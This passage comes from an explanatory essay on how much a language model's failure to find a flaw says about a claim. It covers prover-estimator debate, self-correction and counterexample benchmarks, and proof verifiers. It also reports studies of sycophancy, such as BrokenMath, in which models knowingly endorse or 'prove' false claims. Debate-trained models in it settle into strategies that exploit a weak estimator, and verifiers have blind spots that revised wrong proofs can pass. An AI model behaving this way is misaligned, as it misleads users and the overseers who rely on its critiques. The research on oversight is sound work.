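Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows it does, without revealing what they are, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these assertions must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which could also find the factors. This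 holds only if X divides the range below the square root of RSA-2048, where the smaller prime must lie. If X divides the whole range, the honest debater can always identify a false assertion. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, claiming that some step must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

They don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as support for the proof, without treating the failure to find a factor as support for the dishonest argument. They worry more about cases in which a judge can't see this difference, and mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

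### Prover-estimator debate

Requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in terms that the judge can check would avoid the problem, but it would give up the main benefit of debate, which is that the judge examines only a small part of the argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a different solution. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

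Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, taking account of how they depend on one another. He doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until a human can judge the final claim directly. The reward for each bet depends on the gap between Bob's probability and the one his answers in the next round imply. For the last bet, the gap is between Bob's probability and the human's judgement.

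If Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. If all ten are true and she knows it, the same bet gains 0.1 every time. The protocol thus rewards Alice for knowing that her steps are right, and Bob can defend himself without finding the error.

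Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can expect a positive reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how unstable an argument the protocol allows. This holds as long as she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable in a sense explained below. Second, for any strategy a prover adopts, there is an estimator with not too much more computing power than hers who can limit her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Both guarantees are about averages, so they don't ensure the right verdict in every debate.

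An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so a 25% chance of error in each could at worst make the conclusion certain to fail, and ρ is 4. If 100 steps must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to fail, and ρ is 100. With three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 in the drug case but only one part in 100 million in the 100-step case. Alice can win very little in the 100-step case because an estimator could wrongly reject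 the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step.

The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making her argument unstable. But an honest prover who has only an unstable argument can lose. Barnes, in a comment on the 2025 post, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. In her view, judges could always protect themselves by ignoring long, delicate arguments, and the problem was to tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones, which the new protocol does not do. The protocol is most useful for claims that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence, and least useful for long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for those.

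It is also unclear whether training would produce players who behave as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models did not become more truthful, and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the models' size is not the whole explanation. However, models this small are poor at the task to begin with, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models. Other experiments on AI oversight haven't run into obfuscated arguments, but Irving thinks most of them were too underpowered to detect the problem.

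A user can borrow one idea from the protocol without training anything, by asking a critic how likely it is that some step in a long argument is wrong. A critic that can't locate an error may still be able to estimate this, and the estimate can be more useful than a report that it found no error.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

Like Barnes and Christiano's honest debater, people often know that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. Zeno of Elea argued that nobody can cross a room, because they would have to cover half the distance, then half of what remained, and so on through infinitely many stages. Mathematicians can point out that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, but people who had never heard this were also right to reject the conclusion, because they knew that people cross rooms.

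The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in a similar way. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on this style of reply, describes it as running an argument backwards. The sceptic argues from premises to the conclusion that we can't know there is an external world. Moore was surer that he had a hand than of the sceptic's premises, so he concluded that at least one premise was false. Probability theory supports this reply, because premises that logically imply a conclusion can't together be more probable than the conclusion. Someone who is 99.9% sure that things move can give Zeno's premises, taken together, a probability of at most 0.1%, even if each sounds plausible and no critic can fault any of them.

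This kind of reply is dangerous because anyone can use it against anything. The essay cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's discussion of Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian facing biological evidence against the resurrection to an innocent defendant who faces a strong case but remembers not committing the crime. Plantinga holds that faith, like the defendant's memory, can withstand public evidence. Nagel points out that the same reasoning would let believers in a literal six-day creation dismiss the evidence against it as misleading. The probability calculation can't settle this dispute because it takes the person's confidence in the conclusion as given, so the strength of Moore's reply depends on his independent reasons for believing that he has a hand.

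A different defence is that the person judging the argument may be bad at telling true arguments from false ones. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, as did the replies to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when he read other fringe historians, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should accept what professors of archaeology say. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the opinion he had before.

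Alexander acknowledges that people who never acquire this habit are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The habit also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander notes that in some circles, the statement that astrology doesn't work sounds strange. Ignoring arguments entirely is justified only if the ratio is exactly 1, and in most fields people can probably do slightly better than that.

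The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further and defends people who keep full confidence in a controversial belief after studying a counterargument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He argues that if they knew the belief was true beforehand, they can often still know it. Clever people often produce misleading arguments, and an amateur should expect to be unable to fault some of them, so that failure is weak evidence that an argument is sound. An amateur can therefore sometimes dismiss an argument more easily than an expert can.

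Failing to find a flaw in an argument is stronger evidence that the argument is sound for an expert than for an amateur. Suppose an amateur would miss the flaw in 95% of misleading arguments and an expert in only 10%, while neither would find one in a sound argument. Failing to find a flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favor of the argument being sound for the amateur, and 10 for the expert. If both began by giving the counterargument a 1% chance of being sound, the amateur should stay at about 1%, while the expert should go to about 9%.

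Critics of this view object that an amateur who is so easily misled could equally have been misled into the original belief. Someone who can't evaluate climate science has no good reason to trust their own assessment of the arguments for global warming, so their belief is justified by the experts' acceptance of it. That justification would be in doubt if they saw an expert read the same counterargument, fail to answer it and give up the belief. Fantl accepts that learning of the expert's failure may destroy the amateur's knowledge, since it is further evidence. But he denies that amateurs always need the experts' support, because some things, such as the wrongness of certain acts, can be obvious to people with no training. Either way, his defence applies only to beliefs that the person already knows to be true, and people who use a model to test a belief are usually trying to find out whether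 they know it.

### Forecasts and value judgements

With some claims, neither side can produce a decisive argument. The claim from the Kent exercise, that AI will replace most jobs within ten years, is a forecast, and it may be false even if no one today has the evidence to refute it. In an extreme case from Irving and colleagues, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. When nearly all false forecasts of some kind can't be decisively refuted in advance, a critic's failure to refute a forecast of that kind is almost no evidence that it is true.

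Forecasts also allow a form of deception that resembles an obfuscated argument. The halving method for counting primes can also check a long simulation, but only if each step has a single correct outcome. Irving and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. A story about the future with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of coming true as told. An opponent looking for an implausible step won't find one, but can tell an equally plausible story with a different ending. This suggests that such stories can't settle the question, but a dishonest opponent could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast.

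Irving and colleagues would therefore have judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Without the need to justify it, a debater could win every debate by saying "nobody can know". A critic of a forecast can likewise be useful without refuting it, by pointing to evidence that should lower its probability, such as how often similar predictions have failed. If a critic with access to the relevant records finds no such evidence, that supports the forecast more than the critic's failure to find a decisive refutation does.

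People may also disagree about what would refute a value judgement. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives the example of someone who thinks it wrong to eat dogs because dogs are intelligent and can suffer. Pigs are intelligent and can suffer too, so the same argument seems to show that eating pigs is wrong. But someone who is sure that eating pigs is acceptable can reason in the other direction and conclude that eating dogs is acceptable too. The argument shows only that certain beliefs are inconsistent, and each person still has to decide which to give up. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post thought that most serious disagreements are like this. The commenter wrote that wrong beliefs come in sets, so when an argument exposes a contradiction, another belief in the set can explain it away.

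Irving and colleagues also doubted whether debate could lead people away from mistaken moral feelings. They suggested starting with questions that people tend to answer in a biased way without help, to see whether longer debates reduce the bias. Many value judgements rest partly on facts, which a critic can check. If someone thinks it acceptable to eat pigs because pigs feel no pain, evidence that pigs feel pain can remove that reason. But if they think it acceptable because human interests matter more, we would expect a model to fail to refute them whether or not they are right.

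## Whether the model is able to find the flaw

A model can miss a refutation that its search could have reached, as when the shopkeeper's critic never thinks of the next town. Researchers usually measure a model's ability to find flaws on questions with known answers, so that they can count how many wrong answers it rejects.

### A second look at its own answers

Early work separated noticing a flaw from describing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws and point out a flaw. They then tested whether a model's judgements or its written criticisms were better at picking the better of two summaries by the same model. The judgements did better, and the gap didn't narrow in larger models, so the models may have noticed flaws that they didn't describe. The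 criticisms did better when the task was adding six-digit numbers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

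Results have improved since then, most of all where a model can check its answer step by step. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro, to reconsider their answers on six benchmarks. Taken together, the models improved on all six. The gains were especially large on SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers there and made none of its right answers wrong. Checking a SAT answer, like checking the school's timetable, only requires going through the conditions.

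On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the models had nothing comparable to check their answers against. Depending on the model, 55% to 82% of answers were wrong both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right ones, which left its accuracy almost unchanged at about 35%. A model without enough knowledge of chemistry to answer a question will often lack the knowledge needed to find the flaw in its answer.

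These figures count only corrections, so they miss cases where a model detects an error but replaces it with another wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, detecting an error and correcting it are nearly the same, because there is only one other answer to give. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers on three benchmarks. Two of these use yes-or-no questions: BoolQ asks about a short passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang's counts for four models on these two benchmarks can therefore be used to calculate a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate f, and the likelihood ratio of an unchanged answer.

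| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers changed (d) | Right answers changed (f) | Likelihood ratio if unchanged | Right at first | Right among unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 35.0% | 5.4% | 1.5 | 89% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 20.7% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 40.1% | 3.3% | 1.6 | 67% | 76% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 26.5% | 3.4% | 1.3 | 64% | 70% |

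In all four cases, getting the same answer twice was weak evidence that it was right. A changed answer could be misleading too. When Llama-3.1-70B changed an answer, the original had been right 57% of the time, because so many of its first answers were right. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ and found that the more forceful the instruction to switch answers, the more right answers the models changed to wrong ones. They also corrected more errors, but not enough to make up for the loss. A demand for objections may well have a similar effect, raising the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate.

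Training improves a model's ability to find errors. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models verify their own solutions much more accurately after practising that task. One model's detection rate may therefore be a poor guide to that of another model of the same size.

### Programs that fail on some input

Producing a specific refutation can be much harder than suspecting that something is wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs submitted to programming contests on Codeforces. The model sees the problem and the incorrect program, and must construct a valid input for which the program gives the wrong output. A computer then runs the incorrect program and a correct one on that input and compares the outputs.

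The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, broke 8.6% of the programs when simply asked to, and 8.9% when given worked examples. But based on its contest rating, it could solve about 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 broke 5.8% of the programs, or 8.6% when it could run code, but could solve an estimated 44.0% of the problems. The solve rates are estimated from ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact.

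Not knowing the right solution explains little of the failure to find counterexamples. When the researchers showed o3-mini a correct program, its success rate rose only to 9.3%. In principle, a model can find a counterexample by writing a slow program simple enough to be reliable, then running it and the flawed program on random inputs until their outputs differ. When prompted to do this, o3-mini succeeded 8.3% of the time. Averaged over the models, 35% of these attempts ended with a supposed counterexample that didn't work, usually because the model's simple program contained a mistake.

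A correct program has no input that breaks it, so f is 0 for objections that pass the computer's check. With d at 0.09, the likelihood ratio of a failed search was 1/0.91, or about 1.1, so the model's failure to break one of these programs was almost no evidence that the program worked.

However, the researchers chose programs that were hard to break. They gave priority to those that had passed all the organisers' original tests before a human competitor broke them, and dropped 58 of 403 because random inputs could break them. Models should find ordinary bugs more often. The models tested also date from early 2025, and today's would probably do far better. In the TerminalBench study, newer agents' own checks exposed 61% of their wrong solutions, though those errors weren't chosen to be hard to find.

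REFUTE found no clear relation between a model's success at finding the flaw in a program and the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the programmer or the number of tests the program had passed before failing. If this holds more widely, including for stronger critics, a user can't assume that a model's failure to find a flaw is more informative on an easy problem than on a hard one.

A similar task in mathematics is finding counterexamples to false statements. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. Without the word "closed" the statement is false, because f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained models on false statements made in this way, by removing conditions from proven theorems. The trained model found substantially more counterexamples than the existing models it was compared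 with. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that the training set had about 575,000 altered theorems, and that learning to falsify carried over to kinds of problem that were absent from training. Some of the weakness that REFUTE measured may therefore exist because developers had rarely trained models to refute claims.

### The probability of "True"

Instead of waiting for an objection, a user with access to a model's internal scores can measure its doubt directly. In self-verification, the model that gave an answer sees the question and the answer again and has to say whether the answer is correct. Suppose it gives the word "True" a raw score of a and the word "False" a raw score of b. Then its confidence in the answer is

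P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If the scores are equal, the confidence is 50%. If "True" scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether this second question is worth asking. The main baseline, which needs no second question, was the average log-probability per word fragment that the model had originally assigned to the answer. Phalod used ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

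| Model | Science: average likelihood | Science: self-verification | Misconceptions: average likelihood | Misconceptions: self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |

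For Qwen-7B, self-verification was far better than average likelihood on science questions but only slightly better on misconceptions. For three of the other models, it was worse on misconceptions. TinyLlama's figure of 0.363 is well below chance, so when given one right and one wrong answer, the model was usually more confident in the wrong one.

Average likelihood is also a weak baseline. Phalod tried the total log-probability of the answer, without dividing by its length, which also needs no second question. With Qwen-7B, this reached 0.753 on science, below self-verification, but 0.742 on misconceptions, well above self-verification. The comparison isn't exact, because the two scoring rules sometimes select different answers. Still, the model's first response apparently contained information about its misconceptions that its later verdict didn't reflect.

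All five models are small, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The larger Qwen model judged its own answers much better than the smaller one did, but the DeepSeek model judged poorly despite its size, so scale alone doesn't guarantee that a model can judge its answers well. Phalod also warns that the two benchmarks differ in several ways. Their contrasting results fit the idea that misconceptions are harder to detect than slips in reasoning, but don't establish it.

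### Errors the model believes

We should expect a model to find a mistake in its calculation more easily than a false belief it learned in training. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398, it can redo the multiplication and get 408, because it can multiply and only made a slip. But if it has learned the myth that Napoleon was unusually short from thousands of repetitions, it checks that answer using the same associations that produced it. Those associations support the answer, so the model finds nothing to object to.

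However, models have often learned the correction too, because people also write to debunk myths. A model may repeat the myth when asked about it directly but give the correction when asked for objections. Asking for counterarguments helps with errors of this kind, but it can't help when the model has learned nothing that contradicts the claim. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, makes the same point that a model's self-criticism can't identify information the model lacks.

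*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model approves its own mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered more than 7,000 trivia questions and was then asked whether each answer was correct. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so d was 0.32, f was 0.02, and the likelihood ratio of its approval was about 1.4. The model was right on 75.5% of the questions, and its approval raised the probability that an answer was right only to about 82%.

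Gemma was much better at catching errors it hadn't made. Kumaran and colleagues measured this with d′, where 0 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and higher is better. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers. When they inserted wrong answers from elsewhere, it scored 2.57 on plausible ones and 5.08 on ones unrelated to the question. This makes sense because a model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so its own mistakes tend to be the wrong answers it rates most plausible. A model probably has more trouble finding flaws in a claim it helped a user develop, as with Karpathy's blog post, than in one the user developed alone.

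Models are also more confident in an answer simply because it appears to be theirs. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models identical answers, either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured the model's confidence. They recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which improved calibration. But they asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong, so anything that made an overconfident model less confident in general would have improved calibration. The result doesn't show that models detect more errors this way, and presenting a claim as the user's may encourage sycophancy.

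#### Asking a different model

Suppose two critics each miss 40% of false claims and never object to true ones. Silence from one critic then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favor of the claim. If their misses are independent, both miss a false claim 16% of the time, and silence from both has a ratio of 6.3. If the second critic misses 80% of the false claims that the first misses, both miss 32%, and the ratio is 3.1. The second critic's silence adds little evidence in this case because the two have correlated errors, meaning they tend to miss the same false claims.

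MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues in which a critic's blind spot came from the model it was built on. They built one "activation oracle", a model trained to interpret another model's internal activity, on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle often missed the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one, and the pattern recurred in 20 models that each had a secret word. Detecting a planted fixation is very different from criticising a claim, but the result supports choosing a critic with a different origin.

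Models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text, so a second model could repeat a mistake that is common in that text. The shopkeeper would probably learn more from a second model that can search local records than from one that only has different training.

### Proofs that pass every check

Systems that write mathematical proofs accept a proof when a model checks it and finds no errors. In 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A language model writes a proof, then, under different instructions, lists any errors it finds. The model revises the proof in response and checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof once it has passed five checks in a row. The pipeline solved five of the six problems in that year's contest.

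DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, uses a verifier trained to score proofs and find their flaws. Because a verifier can report flaws that don't exist, DeepSeek also trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws are real. On the hardest problems, the system looks for a proof that passes 64 separate checks.

Such a strict rule is practical only if false alarms are very rare. If each check independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof passes all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. If the chance is 1%, a correct proof passes about half the time.

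As with asking a critic again, running more checks doesn't catch the wrong proofs that the verifier always misses. Suppose these make up 5% of wrong proofs, and each check has a 40% chance of missing any other wrong proof. About 6% of wrong proofs would then pass five checks, and 5% would pass 64. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the model writes a correct proof. If half its proofs are correct and these always pass, about 94% of the proofs that pass five checks are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, the figure is about 14%, so a system that keeps generating proofs until one passes will usually end up with a wrong one.

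Revision can make this worse. When the model revises a proof to answer the verifier's objections, it fixes the errors that the verifier found and leaves the rest, so wrong proofs that survive are likely to contain errors of kinds that the verifier often misses. The number of olympiad problems solved doesn't measure this risk. To measure it, someone would have to give the verifier proofs that experts know to be wrong, including ones revised to satisfy it, and count how many it accepts.

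Other checks count reasoning as supported only if it passes a test, not just because no flaw was found. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turns a model's reasoning into a program, runs the program on an altered version of the question and compares the result with the model's own answer to that version. The two matched for 54.5% of correct pieces of reasoning and 16.4% of wrong ones, so a match had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favor of the reasoning being correct. A mismatch was weaker evidence of an error, because the model often got the altered question wrong even when its original reasoning was sound. A detector that didn't run any code flagged one class of wrong reasoning less often than it flagged correct reasoning, so for errors of that class, the lack of a flag was evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

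Formal checking doesn't depend on a critic's ability to notice errors. In Lean, a proof language, the author must spell out every step, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that month's announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude. Readers can rely on such a proof without knowing how good Claude is at finding its own mistakes.

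They still need to know that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n looks true, but in Lean it fails when n is 0. *Learning to Disprove* uses its counterexample search to find true theorems that have been mistranslated into false statements. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a translation includes contradictory conditions, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original claim. No counterexample can reveal this, because the mistranslated statement is true. Someone has to compare the statement with the original, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

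### Judgements without an answer key

Many claims that people want to test, such as whether a research plan is worth pursuing, have no formal check and no agreed answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and models have to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

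Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model in the study was clearly better than guessing. If a judge is equally reliable whichever proposal is better, its preference for one proposal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.60/0.40) for Fable 5 and about 3.3 (0.77/0.23) for a researcher.

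The benchmark tests choices between proposals, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model can find flaws. Because nobody carried out the proposed research, a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that disagreement among experts makes the true answer unclear. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, counting answers given at any level of confidence. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better with more thought, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

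Some of the models' failures had little to do with the merits of the proposals. Reversing the order of a pair changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

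## Whether the model says what it finds

A model may find a flaw in a claim but leave it out of its reply. Premise 3 fails this way if the shopkeeper's critic recalls that trade fell just as far in the next town, but tells her only that other factors may have contributed. A critic that had not recalled the next town could write the same reply, so researchers need indirect ways to tell the two cases apart.

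### Sycophancy, honest error and obedience

Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. If the model can't subtract, its agreement is an error rather than sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, rule out such errors by counting only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. On those questions, they call agreement with a false claim sycophantic and agreement with a true claim genuine.

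They also found signs of this difference inside the models. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the activity linked to the two kinds of agreement was almost identical in the early stages of processing but clearly different by the middle ones. Adding the pattern linked to sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones. This suggests that a model can register that a claim is false and still agree with it, at least on simple questions.

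A model may also argue for a falsehood because someone told it to. If a teacher requests an essay defending a flat Earth, a model that writes one is following instructions, and the teacher knows the essay is one-sided. Obedience is harder to distinguish from sycophancy when a user asks for a proof of something she believes. The model can treat "prove this" as an order, or as a question to which "it's false" is a possible answer. Both obedience and sycophancy can leave a flaw unmentioned, but changing the instruction should fix the first, while a sycophantic model will still respond to what the user seems to believe.

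### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) asked models to prove 501 false theorems. GPT-5-mini, which could see the solutions, rewrote more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions for school students as false statements that would look plausible to someone without the solution. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. A second reviewer checked 100 of the problems and flagged two as nearly trivial and one as possibly true.

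A reply could do one of four things:

- disprove the false statement and recover the original theorem;
- recover the original without disproving the false statement;
- notice that the statement was false without recovering the original;
- offer a proof of the false statement.

Petrov and colleagues counted only the last as sycophantic. They had GPT-5-mini classify each reply five times and used the majority label, which matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 240 replies.

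The table shows how often each model "proved" a false theorem. The last two columns cover only the 318 problems that asked for a proof rather than a number or formula, and split them by whether the model had solved the original problem.

| Model | False theorems "proved" | Original problems solved | "Proved", original solved | "Proved", original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
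| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 64.7% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 50.4% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 48.5% | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 39.6% | 51.7% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 47.1% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 44.1% | 37.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% | 33.6% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 32.5% | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.9% | 37.9% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
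| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

GPT-5's 20.8% rate on problems it had solved is hard to attribute to inability, because someone who can solve the original problem should easily see why the altered version is false. The 47.2% rate on problems it hadn't solved is ambiguous. GPT-5 may have lacked the mathematics to see the flaw, or it may have gone along with the user as it did on problems it could solve. Most of its false proofs are ambiguous in this way. Its overall rate on proof problems was 38.4%, which implies that it solved about a third of the originals, so only about 22 of its roughly 122 false proofs were on problems it had solved.

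Even those 22 don't show that GPT-5 noticed the flaw and didn't mention it. It may have started on a proof without asking whether the statement was true. Petrov and colleagues tested whether it would help to tell models to check the statement before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 points, to about 36%. The instruction contained no mathematics, so about half of the model's false proofs seem to have resulted from how it approached the task. For Qwen3-4B, the instruction reduced the rate from 55.5% to 43.7%. Having the model repeatedly check its own proof had a similar effect, and adding a warning about sycophancy to that procedure brought the rate down to 32.1%.

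Sycophancy doesn't fully explain why models offer proofs of false theorems. In one test, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B behaved much as before, but the weaker models offered false proofs more often, by up to 15.6 points. These weaker models seem inclined to accept statements regardless of who made them.

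### Asking for the opposite proof

Petrov and colleagues tested whether the models believed the false theorems by telling Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each one. It tried to disprove the original statement in 97.7% of cases and misunderstood the problem in the rest. Since it had offered proofs of 55.5% of the same statements when told to prove them, it must have argued both for and against at least 53% of them.

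The framing of the request therefore largely determined which side the model argued. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the user's belief shaped its answers more than its own understanding did. However, the 97.7% counts attempts, and a model that could not tell whether a statement was true would also attempt whatever it was told to do. Qwen3-4B solved only a third of the original problems, so many of its disproofs may have been wrong. To test whether it could tell that the statements were false, someone would have to check the disproofs and also tell it to disprove true theorems. If it attempted to disprove those just as often, its attempts would not indicate which statements were true.

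Explicitly asking a model for objections seems to overcome most of its tendency to avoid contradicting a statement, which helps people who use it as a critic. But a model that follows this request will also produce objections to true claims, so the fact that it argues against a claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

### False claims from new research

The best models have since become much more candid about failed proofs. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe BrokenArXiv, a test that they renew each month using new mathematics papers. Since August 2026 it has consisted of claims that a recent paper refuted, such as a conjecture that turned out to be false. The model has to attempt a proof and scores as follows:

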